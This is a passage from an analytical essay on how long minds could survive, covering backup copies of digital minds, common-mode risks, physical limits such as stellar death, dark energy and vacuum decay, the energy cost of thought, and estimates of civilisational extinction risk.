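Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a better test, in which researchers train an animal, scan it, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. If this worked in a fly, people would learn much more about their own prospects than they can from a virtual fly that walks, because all flies walk.

Forecasts are still fairly optimistic. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the review, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that human emulation will eventually be possible but is likely a few decades away. These forecasts come from people close to the field, who have reasons to be hopeful.

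AI has already made mapping brains much less expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Newer AI methods make far fewer errors, so proofreading samples of about a cubic millimetre now costs roughly as much as imaging them. Superintelligence would presumably reduce the cost much further, but it might not speed up the slow experiments on living brains as much.

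A delay of some decades in developing emulation matters little to someone whose ageing has already stopped, because it only has to arrive before they die in an accident. At Bostrom's hazard of 0.07% a year, 93% of people would survive a wait of a century. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* addresses the more urgent question of whether emulations could arrive soon enough to make the development of superintelligence safer.

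### Copied people and minds that begin as AI

A mind that began as AI would not need to be scanned, because an AI system is already a set of files that its owner can back up by copying. If such systems are or become minds in the full sense, they could have very long lives well before anyone copies a human brain. That would not extend the lives of people alive today, so a forecast that digital minds will last for millions of years could be right even if none of those people live that long.

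People could also easily mistake an imitation for a copy. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas a real emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't. The imitation could last as long as any other file, but that wouldn't extend the writer's life.

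### What copies do to the hazard rate

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculate how many copies a mind would need. Suppose each copy has a probability μ of being lost in a given period, losses are independent, and someone replaces every lost copy from a surviving one before the next period begins. The mind dies only if all N copies are lost in the same period, which has probability μ^N.

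If each copy has a 1% chance of loss per year, a single copy lasts 100 years on average. Two copies last an average of 10,000 years, and three last a million. Five have a combined chance of loss of 10^−10 per year, so they last ten billion years on average.

Almost all of this benefit comes from replacing lost copies. Without replacement, five copies would all be gone after about 230 years on average. If someone checked the copies and replaced any lost ones every ten years instead of every year, each copy would have a 9.6% chance of loss between checks, and the average life would drop from ten billion years to about 1.25 million. A person who wanted to live for a very long time would do better with a few copies that are checked often than with hundreds that nobody replaces.

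However large N is, a fixed number of copies must fail eventually. The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each period:

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

If N is constant, every factor is the same number below 1, so the product shrinks to zero. The product stays above zero only if the risks μ^N(t) add up to a finite total, which requires N to grow.

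Sandberg and Armstrong show that it can grow very slowly. Let N(t) = log_a(t), which means adding one copy each time the elapsed time multiplies by a. Then μ^N(t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ)/ln a. The sum of t^(−b) over all future periods is finite if b is greater than 1, which is the case when a lies between 1 and 1/μ. (The formula gives zero copies at t = 1, but adding a fixed number of copies at the start doesn't affect the result.)

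To see why the limit is 1/μ, suppose again that μ = 1%, so each new copy makes the yearly risk 100 times smaller. Someone starts with five copies and adds a sixth in year 10, a seventh in year 100, and so on. Each stage is ten times as long as the one before but 100 times safer per year, so it adds a tenth as much risk. The total risk of death over all time is about one in a billion. The person would have 14 copies after a billion years and 17 after a trillion. If they instead added a copy only each time the elapsed time had grown a thousandfold, each stage would add ten times as much risk as the one before, and they would certainly die eventually.

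The required rate of copying also stays modest. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that it falls over time towards a limit, which they give as 1/μ. They appear to have meant 1/(1 − μ), since if 1% of copies disappear each year (μ = 0.01), the survivors only have to multiply by about 1.01 to replace them.

They also consider a risk per copy that declines over time in proportion to t^(−α). If α is greater than 1, the total risk is finite and even a single copy has some chance of lasting forever. For slower declines, they say the number of copies must still grow logarithmically. That looks too pessimistic if replacement continues at fixed intervals, because the chance of losing all N copies in any one interval then falls as t^(−αN), and any fixed number of copies greater than 1/α is enough. For example, if the risk per copy fell in proportion to 1/√t (α = 1/2), three copies would be enough.

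### When the copies are not independent

The analysis so far assumes that copies are lost independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong admit is very hard to arrange in practice. Copies might orbit the same unstable star, or a large store of them might tempt terrorists. In one of their examples, a fraction r of the copies always share a fate, so together they protect only as well as a single copy. Matching N independent copies then takes (N − 1)/(1 − r) copies. If half of them share a fate, for example, eight copies protect as well as five independent ones.

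Partial correlation of this kind hardly matters. Even if the mind needed the square of the original number of copies, the total would grow only as the square of the logarithm of time. If it needed exponentially more copies, the total would grow in proportion to time, which is harder but not obviously impossible.

The system that manages the copies can also fail, by not noticing a loss or by replacing a good copy with a damaged one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent management systems, with a higher-level system to replace any that break. The number of management systems would also grow logarithmically, as would the number of levels above them, though much more slowly.

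Physics limits the number of copies. On the simplest theoretical computer, which makes one copy at a time, the number can grow only in proportion to time. Real machines can make many at once, but nothing travels faster than light, so all the copies must fit inside a sphere whose radius grows at most at light speed. Because each copy takes up some matter, their number cannot grow faster than the cube of time. Both limits are far above the logarithmic growth that the theorem requires. The expansion of the universe would eventually put new material out of reach and the number of copies would stop growing, but 17 copies would already have a hazard of 10^−34 a year. Matter may not remain stable enough to store information at all, which is a more serious limit. The later section on physics covers this and the supply of energy.

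### Risks that reach every copy

A *common-mode risk* destroys all copies at once. If its hazard is c, the total hazard is μ^N + c, so adding copies can't bring it below c. The next table adds a common-mode risk of one in a million a year to the earlier example.

| Copies | Average life with independent losses only | Average life with the common-mode risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
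| 2 | 10,000 years | 9,900 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 990,000 years |
| 5 | 10 billion years | 999,900 years |

After the fifth copy, an unlimited number of further copies would add only 100 years in total. Halving the common-mode risk (the risk of losing every copy at once) would add nearly a million years. Sandberg and Armstrong are right to expect common-mode risks to dominate in reality, because independent losses become negligible after the first few copies.

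Ordinary data decay is probably not one of the common-mode risks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human mind would take about one to three petabytes, roughly a millionth the size of the raw images from the scan. If each stored bit had a one-in-100-billion chance of flipping each day, a single two-petabyte copy would pick up 160,000 errors daily. But if the system stored every bit in five places and reset all five to the majority value each day, the chance of any lasting error in a billion years would be less than one in 10,000.

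Software is more dangerous because all the copies probably run on similar programs, so malicious software that can get into one can get into the rest. A faulty update could do the same damage by accident. Replacing copies frequently protects well against fires, but it makes both of these problems worse because the copies have to be connected. If an attacker corrupts three copies out of five, a system that trusts the majority will overwrite the two good ones.

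The natural defence is to keep some copies offline, on different hardware and with older software. These copies would be out of date, so a person restored from one would lose some memories. If someone refreshed the offline copies every ten years and an attack destroyed everything else once in a thousand years, the person would lose about five years of memories per millennium, which seems a small loss for the added safety. An attacker could still reach the offline copies when someone connected them for refreshing, or tamper with a mind so subtly that nobody noticed before the next refresh.

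A digital mind could also lose all its copies for legal or financial reasons. Copies on three continents provide little protection if one company owns all the data centres, or if one government can order their deletion. A person could spread their copies among rival countries, but a future world government might remove that option. A digital mind also needs somebody to pay for storage indefinitely, whereas someone with a biological body doesn't die as soon as they run out of money. However, a digital mind can be paused. If it could no longer afford to run, it might be kept on a shelf for centuries and then restarted, provided the storage medium lasted that long and someone wanted to restart it.

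Digital minds with backups can survive hardware failure as long as factories keep making replacements. If a civilisation lost the ability to manufacture computers, its digital minds would survive only as long as the existing machines and storage lasted, so a collapse that left many biological survivors could still kill every digital person. Keeping extra copies is also risky because someone could steal one and run it against its will.

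*Keeping Bits Safe* points out that the longer people keep data, the more likely they are to lose some, even with backups. *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems* (2012) proposes a framework for estimating how rare, large-scale events affect data stored in several places. Both papers concern files that nobody has much reason to destroy, but someone might have a reason to destroy a digital mind.

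Confirming that the common-mode risk is as low as one in a million a year would be very difficult. A thousand years of running one storage system without a total loss would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 0.3% a year. Confirming one in a million would take three million years without a total loss, or 3,000 separate systems each running for a thousand years. Even that test would provide little evidence about events that could destroy all the systems together. An estimate of millions of years therefore has to rest on an argument about what could go wrong, and the main danger is a hazard nobody has thought of.

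### Living faster

A digital mind might also fit more life into each calendar year by running faster than a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of a successful emulation allows this. At 1,000 times human speed, a million subjective years would pass in 1,000 calendar years. If the hazard per calendar year stayed the same, the hazard per subjective year would be 1,000 times lower.

This makes a million-year life look much less extravagant. An even chance of living that long would then require a hazard no lower than the 0.07% per calendar year that a healthy 20-year-old already faces. (It would also require much faster computers. From the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse, running a human brain at normal speed would take very roughly 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and running it 1,000 times faster would take 1,000 times as many. They regard memory and the connections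 between chips as tighter limits than raw processing power.)

To a fast mind, the outside world would seem extremely slow. If a biological friend took a minute to reply, the wait would feel like nearly 17 hours, so fast minds would presumably spend most of their time with each other. They would also need more frequent backups, because losing one calendar day would mean losing almost three years of experience.

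How much safety digital minds gain by running faster depends on the source of the danger. Asteroids and earthquakes arrive at the same rate however fast anyone thinks, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's warning applies to wars and new technologies, which would arrive sooner in a society of fast minds. If the first kind of hazard is h per calendar year, the second is k per subjective year, and minds experience s subjective years per calendar year, the total hazard per subjective year is h/s + k. Greater speed reduces only the first term.

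Suppose h is one in a thousand and k is one in 100,000. At normal speed, a person would live about 990 years on average. At 1,000 times that speed, they would live about 91,000 subjective years, far longer but still well short of a million. Those 91,000 years would pass in 91 calendar years, so their life would seem short to a biological friend.

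## When does physics bring life to an end?

Backup copies cannot protect a mind against the death of all stars or the decay of the matter that stores the copies. Such events limit how long any life, biological or digital, can last.

Adams and Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, worked out what known physics implies for planets, stars and galaxies over roughly the next 10^100 years, assuming that the laws of physics stay the same. Their paper predates the 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so the table updates their timeline.

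| Event | Years from now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes too hot for life | About 1 billion | Firm, though the date is approximate |
| The universe collapses | 20 billion or more, if ever | Speculative |
| The last ordinary stars burn out | About 10^14 | Firm, unless the universe collapses first |
| Protons decay | More than 10^34, if ever | Many theories predict it, but nobody has seen it |
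| White dwarfs evaporate | At most about 10^78 | One calculation, using a disputed method |
| The largest black holes evaporate | Up to about 10^98 | Widely accepted theory, never observed |
| The vacuum decays | Any time, or never | Possible, at an unknown rate |

### The Sun and the other stars

The Sun brightens by roughly 10% every billion years as helium builds up in its core. In about a billion years, Earth will probably be so warm that its oceans begin to escape into space. Most of the uncertainty about this date comes from modelling clouds and climate, since the Sun's behaviour is well understood. Several billion years later, the Sun will swell into a red giant. Adams and Laughlin explain that Earth may escape being swallowed, because the Sun will lose mass and the planet's orbit will widen. If the Sun does swallow Earth, the planet will spiral inwards within about 50 years.

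A sunshade that blocked a tenth of the sunlight would offset a billion years of brightening, and people could also move to another star.

A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about 10^13 years, a thousand times the Sun's lifetime, because it burns slowly and keeps mixing fresh hydrogen into its core. New stars will keep forming until the galaxy runs out of gas, which Adams and Laughlin expect in 10^12 to 10^14 years. The last small stars will burn out at about that time.

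After that, the main source of new stars will be collisions between brown dwarfs, objects slightly too light to burn hydrogen on their own. Based on Adams and Laughlin's figures, the galaxy would have about one such collision every 100 billion years. Even if every collision made a star that lasted 10 trillion years, only about a hundred would be shining at any time.

Usable energy could remain available after the stars stop shining. Stars radiate nearly all their energy into empty space. A civilisation that could take them apart and store their hydrogen could burn it much more slowly.

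### Could the universe collapse first?

*Dark energy* is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy per unit volume of empty space. If that is right and the constant is positive, the universe will expand forever, and all but the nearest galaxies will eventually move out of reach.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. The apparent size of that separation at different distances from Earth shows how fast space was expanding at different times. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, applied this method to three years of data and found signs that dark energy is weakening.

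The strength of the evidence against constant dark energy depends on which measurements are combined with DESI's. volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports 3.1 sigma for DESI together with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Adding observations of exploding stars gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3.1-sigma deviation about once in 500 tries and a 4.2-sigma deviation about once in 37,000. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery. These odds don't account for calibration errors, which can imitate a real effect.

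Evidence on whether dark energy is constant has since moved in both directions. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result shifted part of the evidence back towards a constant. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, but calls a future collapse a remote possibility. DESI's full five-year analysis should appear in 2027.

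If dark energy weakens, whether the universe collapses depends on what remains once the changing part has faded. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) proposes that dark energy has two parts, a very light field called an axion and a negative cosmological constant. In this model, the axion's energy currently outweighs the constant and drives the acceleration. As it fades, the negative constant takes over and pulls everything back together. With the values that fit the data best, expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances between galaxies are 1.69 times what they are now, and the universe collapses about 9 billion years after that. The paper's lifespan of 33 billion years counts from the Big Bang, so about 20 billion years remain.

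The prediction is sensitive to its assumptions. Using the average parameter values instead of the best-fitting ones moves the collapse to about 26 billion years from now. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that the data also allow a cosmological constant of exactly zero, in which case the universe never collapses. They also start from the 4.2-sigma evidence for changing dark energy, although 4.2 sigma is the top of the range.

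The idea is older than the DESI results. *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* (2002) found that a similar axion model would typically lead to collapse within 10 to 20 billion years. *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* (2003) added that many models of dark energy still fit the observations with a tiny negative constant added. Making that constant a hundred times smaller would delay the collapse roughly tenfold. Measurements can therefore move the earliest possible collapse further into the future, but they can never prove that expansion will last forever.

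### The decay of matter and black holes

Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay. For the simplest kind of decay, Adams and Laughlin give a lifetime between 10^32 and 10^49 years and use 10^37 as a representative value. Experiments at the Super-Kamiokande detector have since raised the lower limit on the proton's lifetime to about 2.4 × 10^34 years for one leading form of decay. More complicated kinds of decay could take up to 10^200 years, and protons may not decay at all.

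Life could cope with proton decay for a long time. If protons have a lifetime of 10^37 years, a one-kilogram computer would lose a proton or neutron about once every 17 billion years, and its owner could replace the missing atoms. The decays would also supply a little power. A dead star of the Sun's mass would give off about 400 watts, which Adams and Laughlin compare to a few light bulbs. But the spare matter would decay too, and no planets would remain after about 10^38 years.

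If protons are stable, gravity may still destroy solid objects. Physicists expect black holes to evaporate because pairs of particles appear and vanish in empty space, and near a black hole some of them escape and carry energy away. Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production*, argue that any object's gravity curves space enough to separate a few of these pairs, so other objects evaporate too. Denser objects would evaporate faster. They calculate that neutron stars would last at most about 10^68 years, white dwarfs 10^78 and the Moon 3 × 10^89. An earlier estimate for white dwarfs, assuming stable protons, was as high as 10^1100 years.

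Nobody has observed this effect, and Falcke and colleagues see little hope of ever observing it in large objects. Other physicists published a criticism of the underlying method in 2024, and the team replied. Even if the calculation is right, it matters only if protons last longer than 10^78 years, since otherwise white dwarfs will already have disappeared.

Black holes would be the last large stores of energy. One with a million times the Sun's mass takes about 10^83 years to evaporate. The time grows with the cube of the mass, so one as massive as a galaxy takes about 10^98 years. The smaller black hole would release only 6 × 10^−38 watts on average.

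### Vacuum decay

Every limit so far has a date, but *vacuum decay* could happen at any moment. The empty space around us may not be in its state of lowest energy. If it isn't, a random quantum event could drop a small region into a lower state. A bubble of the new state would then grow at almost the speed of light, changing the constants of physics inside it and destroying all known forms of matter. Adams and Laughlin say that this could happen tomorrow or after 10^10,000 years, because the timing depends on unknown physics. Calculations since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 suggest that our vacuum may be unstable, but with an expected lifetime far longer than 10^50 years if no undiscovered particles change the result.

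Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody could observe a universe in which the bubble had already arrived. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used Earth's formation date instead. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached their region. Earth formed fairly late, so they inferred with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years on average.

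That bound allows a million-year life but does not guarantee a ten-billion-year one. Backups within one galaxy would not help. Copies in galaxies so far apart that light can no longer travel between them would be safe from the same bubble, but nobody could use one copy to replace another.

### Can life slow down forever?

A finite supply of energy may not have to end life if minds can keep reducing how much they use. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that life could enjoy unlimited subjective time this way. He assumed that a mind can run at any temperature T, with its speed of thought proportional to T. Each thought also uses energy in proportion to T, so the power the mind needs is proportional to T². Cooling the mind therefore reduces its power use faster than it slows its thinking.

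But the mind also has to get rid of its waste heat, and the maximum rate at which a very cold object can radiate heat is proportional to T³, where T is its temperature. The mind produces heat at a rate proportional to T², which falls more slowly than T³ as the temperature drops, so the mind would eventually overheat. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, staying awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T while its radiators run continuously. Its average speed of thought is then proportional to T² and its average power to T³.

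If the mind lets its temperature fall with time as t^(−3/8), its speed of thought falls as t^(−3/4), but its total subjective time still grows without limit, as t^(1/4). Its power falls as t^(−9/8), so it uses a finite amount of energy over all future time. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day. Each doubling of the society's subjective age would multiply its calendar age by 16.

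Krauss and Starkman (2000) argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life cannot last forever by getting colder to save energy if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Constant dark energy creates a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us. Quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off faint radiation, with a temperature of about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Once the rest of the universe has cooled to that temperature, no mind can save energy by getting colder. Every thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. The horizon also limits how much matter anyone can collect.

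Their second objection doesn't depend on dark energy. A system made of a finite amount of matter can only change its energy in discrete steps. When the temperature falls well below the smallest step, the system can no longer process information. Even the alarm clock that ends each hibernation would need energy and would eventually fail. Dyson accepted this for digital minds, but thought that an analogue mind, which stores information in continuous quantities, might escape by growing larger as it cooled, since larger systems can have smaller steps.

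The horizon argument is stronger, but it holds only if dark energy stays constant. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002) considers other causes of acceleration and finds that some could allow life to continue forever. If dark energy faded to exactly zero, the temperature floor would disappear, and whether Dyson's plan could work would again depend on the dispute about quantum limits. If dark energy became negative, the universe would collapse.

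### The energy cost of thinking

How many years of thought could a finite supply of energy buy? In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found the minimum cost of erasing information. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one. The disorder (entropy) of the cell has gone down, so the disorder of its surroundings must go up by at least as much. At temperature T, this releases heat of at least

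E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that each step can run backwards, but they still have to erase the errors that build up.

Suppose emulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the middle of the range given earlier, and each operation erases one bit. A subjective year then involves about 3 × 10^24 erasures. Suppose also that the energy supply is 10^44 joules, roughly what the Sun radiates in its lifetime.

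| Temperature of the surroundings (kelvin) | Minimum energy per subjective year | Subjective years from 10^44 joules |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (room temperature) | 9,000 joules | 10^40 |
| 2.7 (space today) | 80 joules | 10^42 |
| 2 × 10^−30 (the horizon's floor) | 6 × 10^−29 joules | 10^72 |

At room temperature, a year of thought would take about as much energy as half a gram of sugar contains. A real brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses some 70,000 times as much. Even at that rate, the Sun's lifetime output could power more than 10^35 years of thought. Reversible computing could raise the totals, while inefficient hardware would lower them.

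### Is it worth waiting for the cold?

The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of about 10^30. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that this difference could explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computation as possible would save its energy until the universe had cooled. The aliens may therefore be *aestivating*, or sleeping through the hot season as some animals do.

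With constant dark energy, space would take a little over a trillion years to cool to its minimum temperature. A civilisation that waits that long risks being destroyed before it can use its energy. In the long run, the temperature of space falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) about every 17 billion years. Waiting therefore increases the expected amount of computation only if the civilisation's risk of destruction is below about one in 17 billion per year.

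Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the premise that it helps to wait for space to cool. The universe today is full of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and a computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead of heating the background of space, which the hypothesis assumes is the only option. Each bit of remaining order can erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of space. The background would become the only option in the distant future, once that matter is used up.

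A black hole with a million times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^−14 kelvin, some 40 trillion times colder than space, so a civilisation that could drop its waste heat into one would already have a very cold place to put it. The rebuttal seems right about the physics. The total amount of possible thought depends on how much more disorder the available matter can absorb, and cold space is only one way to use that capacity. The factor of 10^30 is therefore not a good reason for civilisations to save resources, though they may have others.

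### More minds or longer lives?

A budget of 10^40 subjective years could give ten billion people 10^30 years each, or 10^34 people a million years each. Energy is therefore no obstacle to even the longest individual lives anyone has proposed. If computing took a trillion times more energy than the theoretical minimum, those ten billion people could still have 10^18 years each. The stars would burn out long before someone thinking at normal human speed used up that share. Faster minds could fit more subjective years into the same period, but would use energy proportionally faster.

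Population growth would make the energy budget a limit much sooner. At the room-temperature minimum, the Sun's output could run about 10^30 human-like minds at a time. A population of ten billion growing 1% a year would reach that number in about 4,700 years, even though its members might hope to live for millions. Expanding to other stars would help for a while, but exponential growth eventually exceeds any expansion limited by the speed of light.

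Once the population stopped growing, births could only replace deaths. With 10^30 minds and an average life of a million years, there would be room for 10^24 new people a year. An average life of a billion years would leave room for a thousandth as many, and if nobody died, there would be room for none. Longer lives would have the small advantage that less of each life went to growing up, since a 20-year childhood is a quarter of an 80-year life but only 0.002% of a million-year one. Apart from that advantage, each extra year for someone already alive would use energy that could have given a year to someone new.

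## Would civilisation survive long enough?

A civilisation can use 10^18 years' worth of energy only if it survives that long. If it has a constant 1% chance of ending each century, it will last 10,000 years on average. Its chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is 0.99^10,000, which is about 2 in 10^44.

Many people who study the subject would consider 1% a century optimistic. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, at one in six within a century. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) collects other estimates, including a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100 from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford and a median of 1% from forecasters on the website Metaculus in 2021. At a constant risk of one in six per century, civilisation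 would last about 550 years on average. For people to live billions of years, that risk would have to fall more than a millionfold and stay that low.

### How the risk would have to fall

Like a mind with backup copies, a civilisation has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly hazards add up to a finite total. The hazard can fall towards zero too slowly for this. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so this civilisation will certainly end. If the risk instead falls with the square of the number of centuries (20%, then 5%, then 2.2%), the sum is finite and the civilisation has a 70% chance of never ending.

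Physics probably rules out surviving forever, so the total risk over a long but finite period matters more than whether that total converges. With the slower decline from 20%, about 3% of civilisations would survive a billion years. With the same decline from a starting risk of 1%, about 85% would, although they too are certain to end eventually. A decline that stops at 0.01% a century is worse than either, because the civilisation can then expect only another million years, however fast the risk fell before.

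### Estimates from track records

The simplest way to estimate how long humanity will last is to treat it as an ordinary species. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a typical species lifespan of about one million years, of which humanity has lived about 300,000. Newberry gives a range of 1 to 10 million years for mammals. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a natural rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species each century, which implies an average lifespan of 500,000 years.

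Humans may be too unusual for any of these averages to apply. They live in nearly every environment on land and can learn about a threat in time to respond, but they are also the only species to have built weapons that might kill all its members. The average for closer relatives, the hominin species, is about 970,000 years, but it doesn't help much because, as Newberry points out, our own species played a central role in many of their extinctions.

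In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have survived to estimate the maximum risk of extinction from natural causes. At a constant risk of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as almost ruled out. At one in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to one in 870,000. The real natural risk could be far below these bounds.

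A long record of survival could be misleading evidence of safety, because only survivors can look back. If a species needs a long time to produce scientists, every species with scientists will have a long record, even in a very dangerous world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. If scientists appear through a chance event that could come early or late, the few species that produce them in dangerous worlds mostly do so early, before something kills them, so their records are short. A long record is then still evidence of safety, and the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two. The bounds fail only if scientists take a nearly fixed time to appear, close to 200,000 years, which the team considers implausible because language and culture presumably developed partly by luck.

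This seems a good argument, but it covers only extinction, and only from natural causes. Someone who depends on advanced medicine or data centres needs more than the survival of the species. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to end humanity, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in. A much smaller catastrophe would be enough to end chip manufacturing.

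The table therefore applies the same calculation to things that have existed for less time. Its last column uses a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If there is nothing special about the present, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of a thing's total lifetime. The future is then between 1/39 as long as the past (if 97.5% of the lifetime is over) and 39 times as long (if 2.5% is over).

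| What has survived | Age in years | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long | Gott's 95% range for the years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 51,000 to 78 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million |
| Cities and writing | 5,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 130 to 195,000 |
| Industrial society | 250 | 1 in 110 | 6 to 9,800 |
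| Humanity with nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 35 | 2 to 3,200 |

The answer varies by a factor of more than 20,000 depending on what we measure. Eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe rules out very little, and humanity has no experience of living with superintelligence.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that the ranges given by Gott's rule are so wide that anyone could have written similar ones without analysis, so their success proves little. The better test is the high probability the rule gives to very long futures. It gives something a 1/(1 + k) chance of lasting more than k times its present age into the future. *Homo sapiens* would have a 17% chance of surviving another million years and a one-in-5,000 chance of surviving another billion. By the same rule, a woman of 100 has an even chance of reaching 200. The rule fails for her because it ignores what we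 know about ageing. When applied to humanity, it also ignores what we know about new weapons and defences.

The rule is equivalent to a hazard of one divided by the thing's age, so it falls as the thing gets older. This is an extreme case of the *Lindy effect*, in which the expected remaining life of something is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, cites a 2023 analysis by Ord. He found that many mechanisms produce the effect and that it can be a useful guide when people know little else about how long something will last.

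One such mechanism is sorting. Suppose a civilisation's risk is constant, but equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1% a century. The average is 3.7%. If the civilisation survives 10,000 years, the 10% figure becomes very unlikely, and the average falls to about 0.4%. The actual risk hasn't changed, but observers have learned that it was probably lower than they feared.

The Lindy effect cannot settle how likely a very long future is. If the hazard at age t is a/t, and a is more than 1, the average remaining life is t/(a − 1). With a = 2, *Homo sapiens* would last another 200,000 years on average. Its chance of lasting another billion years would be one in 25 million, compared with one in 5,000 under Gott's rule (a = 1). A single survivor's age provides almost no evidence about which value of a is right.

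Newberry combines several of these methods. If humanity stays on Earth, he expects it to last one million years, a figure he takes from Ord and bases on natural risks alone. He leaves out human-made risks because an early catastrophe can take away at most a million years, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. This reasoning is right for the average, but the average can be far longer than the typical outcome, as with Zerner's figures.

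If humanity settles the Solar System, he puts its lifespan between one million and five billion years. The upper limit is roughly when the Sun will stop burning steadily. He treats every lifespan in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of about 2.5 billion years. This average depends heavily on that assumption. If each doubling of the lifespan were equally likely instead, the average would be about 590 million years and the median about 70 million. If humanity settles the whole galaxy, he raises the upper limit to ten trillion years, when few new stars will form.

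### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that any technological civilisation might go through, when it has invented ways to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control them. It then either dies or becomes much safer. Ord assumes something similar in his estimates. He puts the chance of catastrophe at one in six within a century, but only about one in two over all time. So if humanity gets through this century, its chance of avoiding catastrophe forever must be about 60%. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop below 60% within three centuries.

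Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak, and that without it a high present risk makes efforts to reduce the risk much less valuable. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk r is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks alone, gains fv, where v is the value of one century. The gain doesn't depend on r. Halving a high risk is more likely to save civilisation than halving a low one, but a civilisation that faces high risks won't last long after being saved, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing this century's risk completely would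 therefore add only one century to the average.

The result depends on measuring the cut as a fraction of the risk. Cutting a single century's risk by one percentage point adds about 5 years if the risk is 20% and about 50 years if it is 2%. Lasting cuts add much more time. Thorstad calculates that reducing the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, would add 45 centuries, which is a large gain but still far short of a million years.

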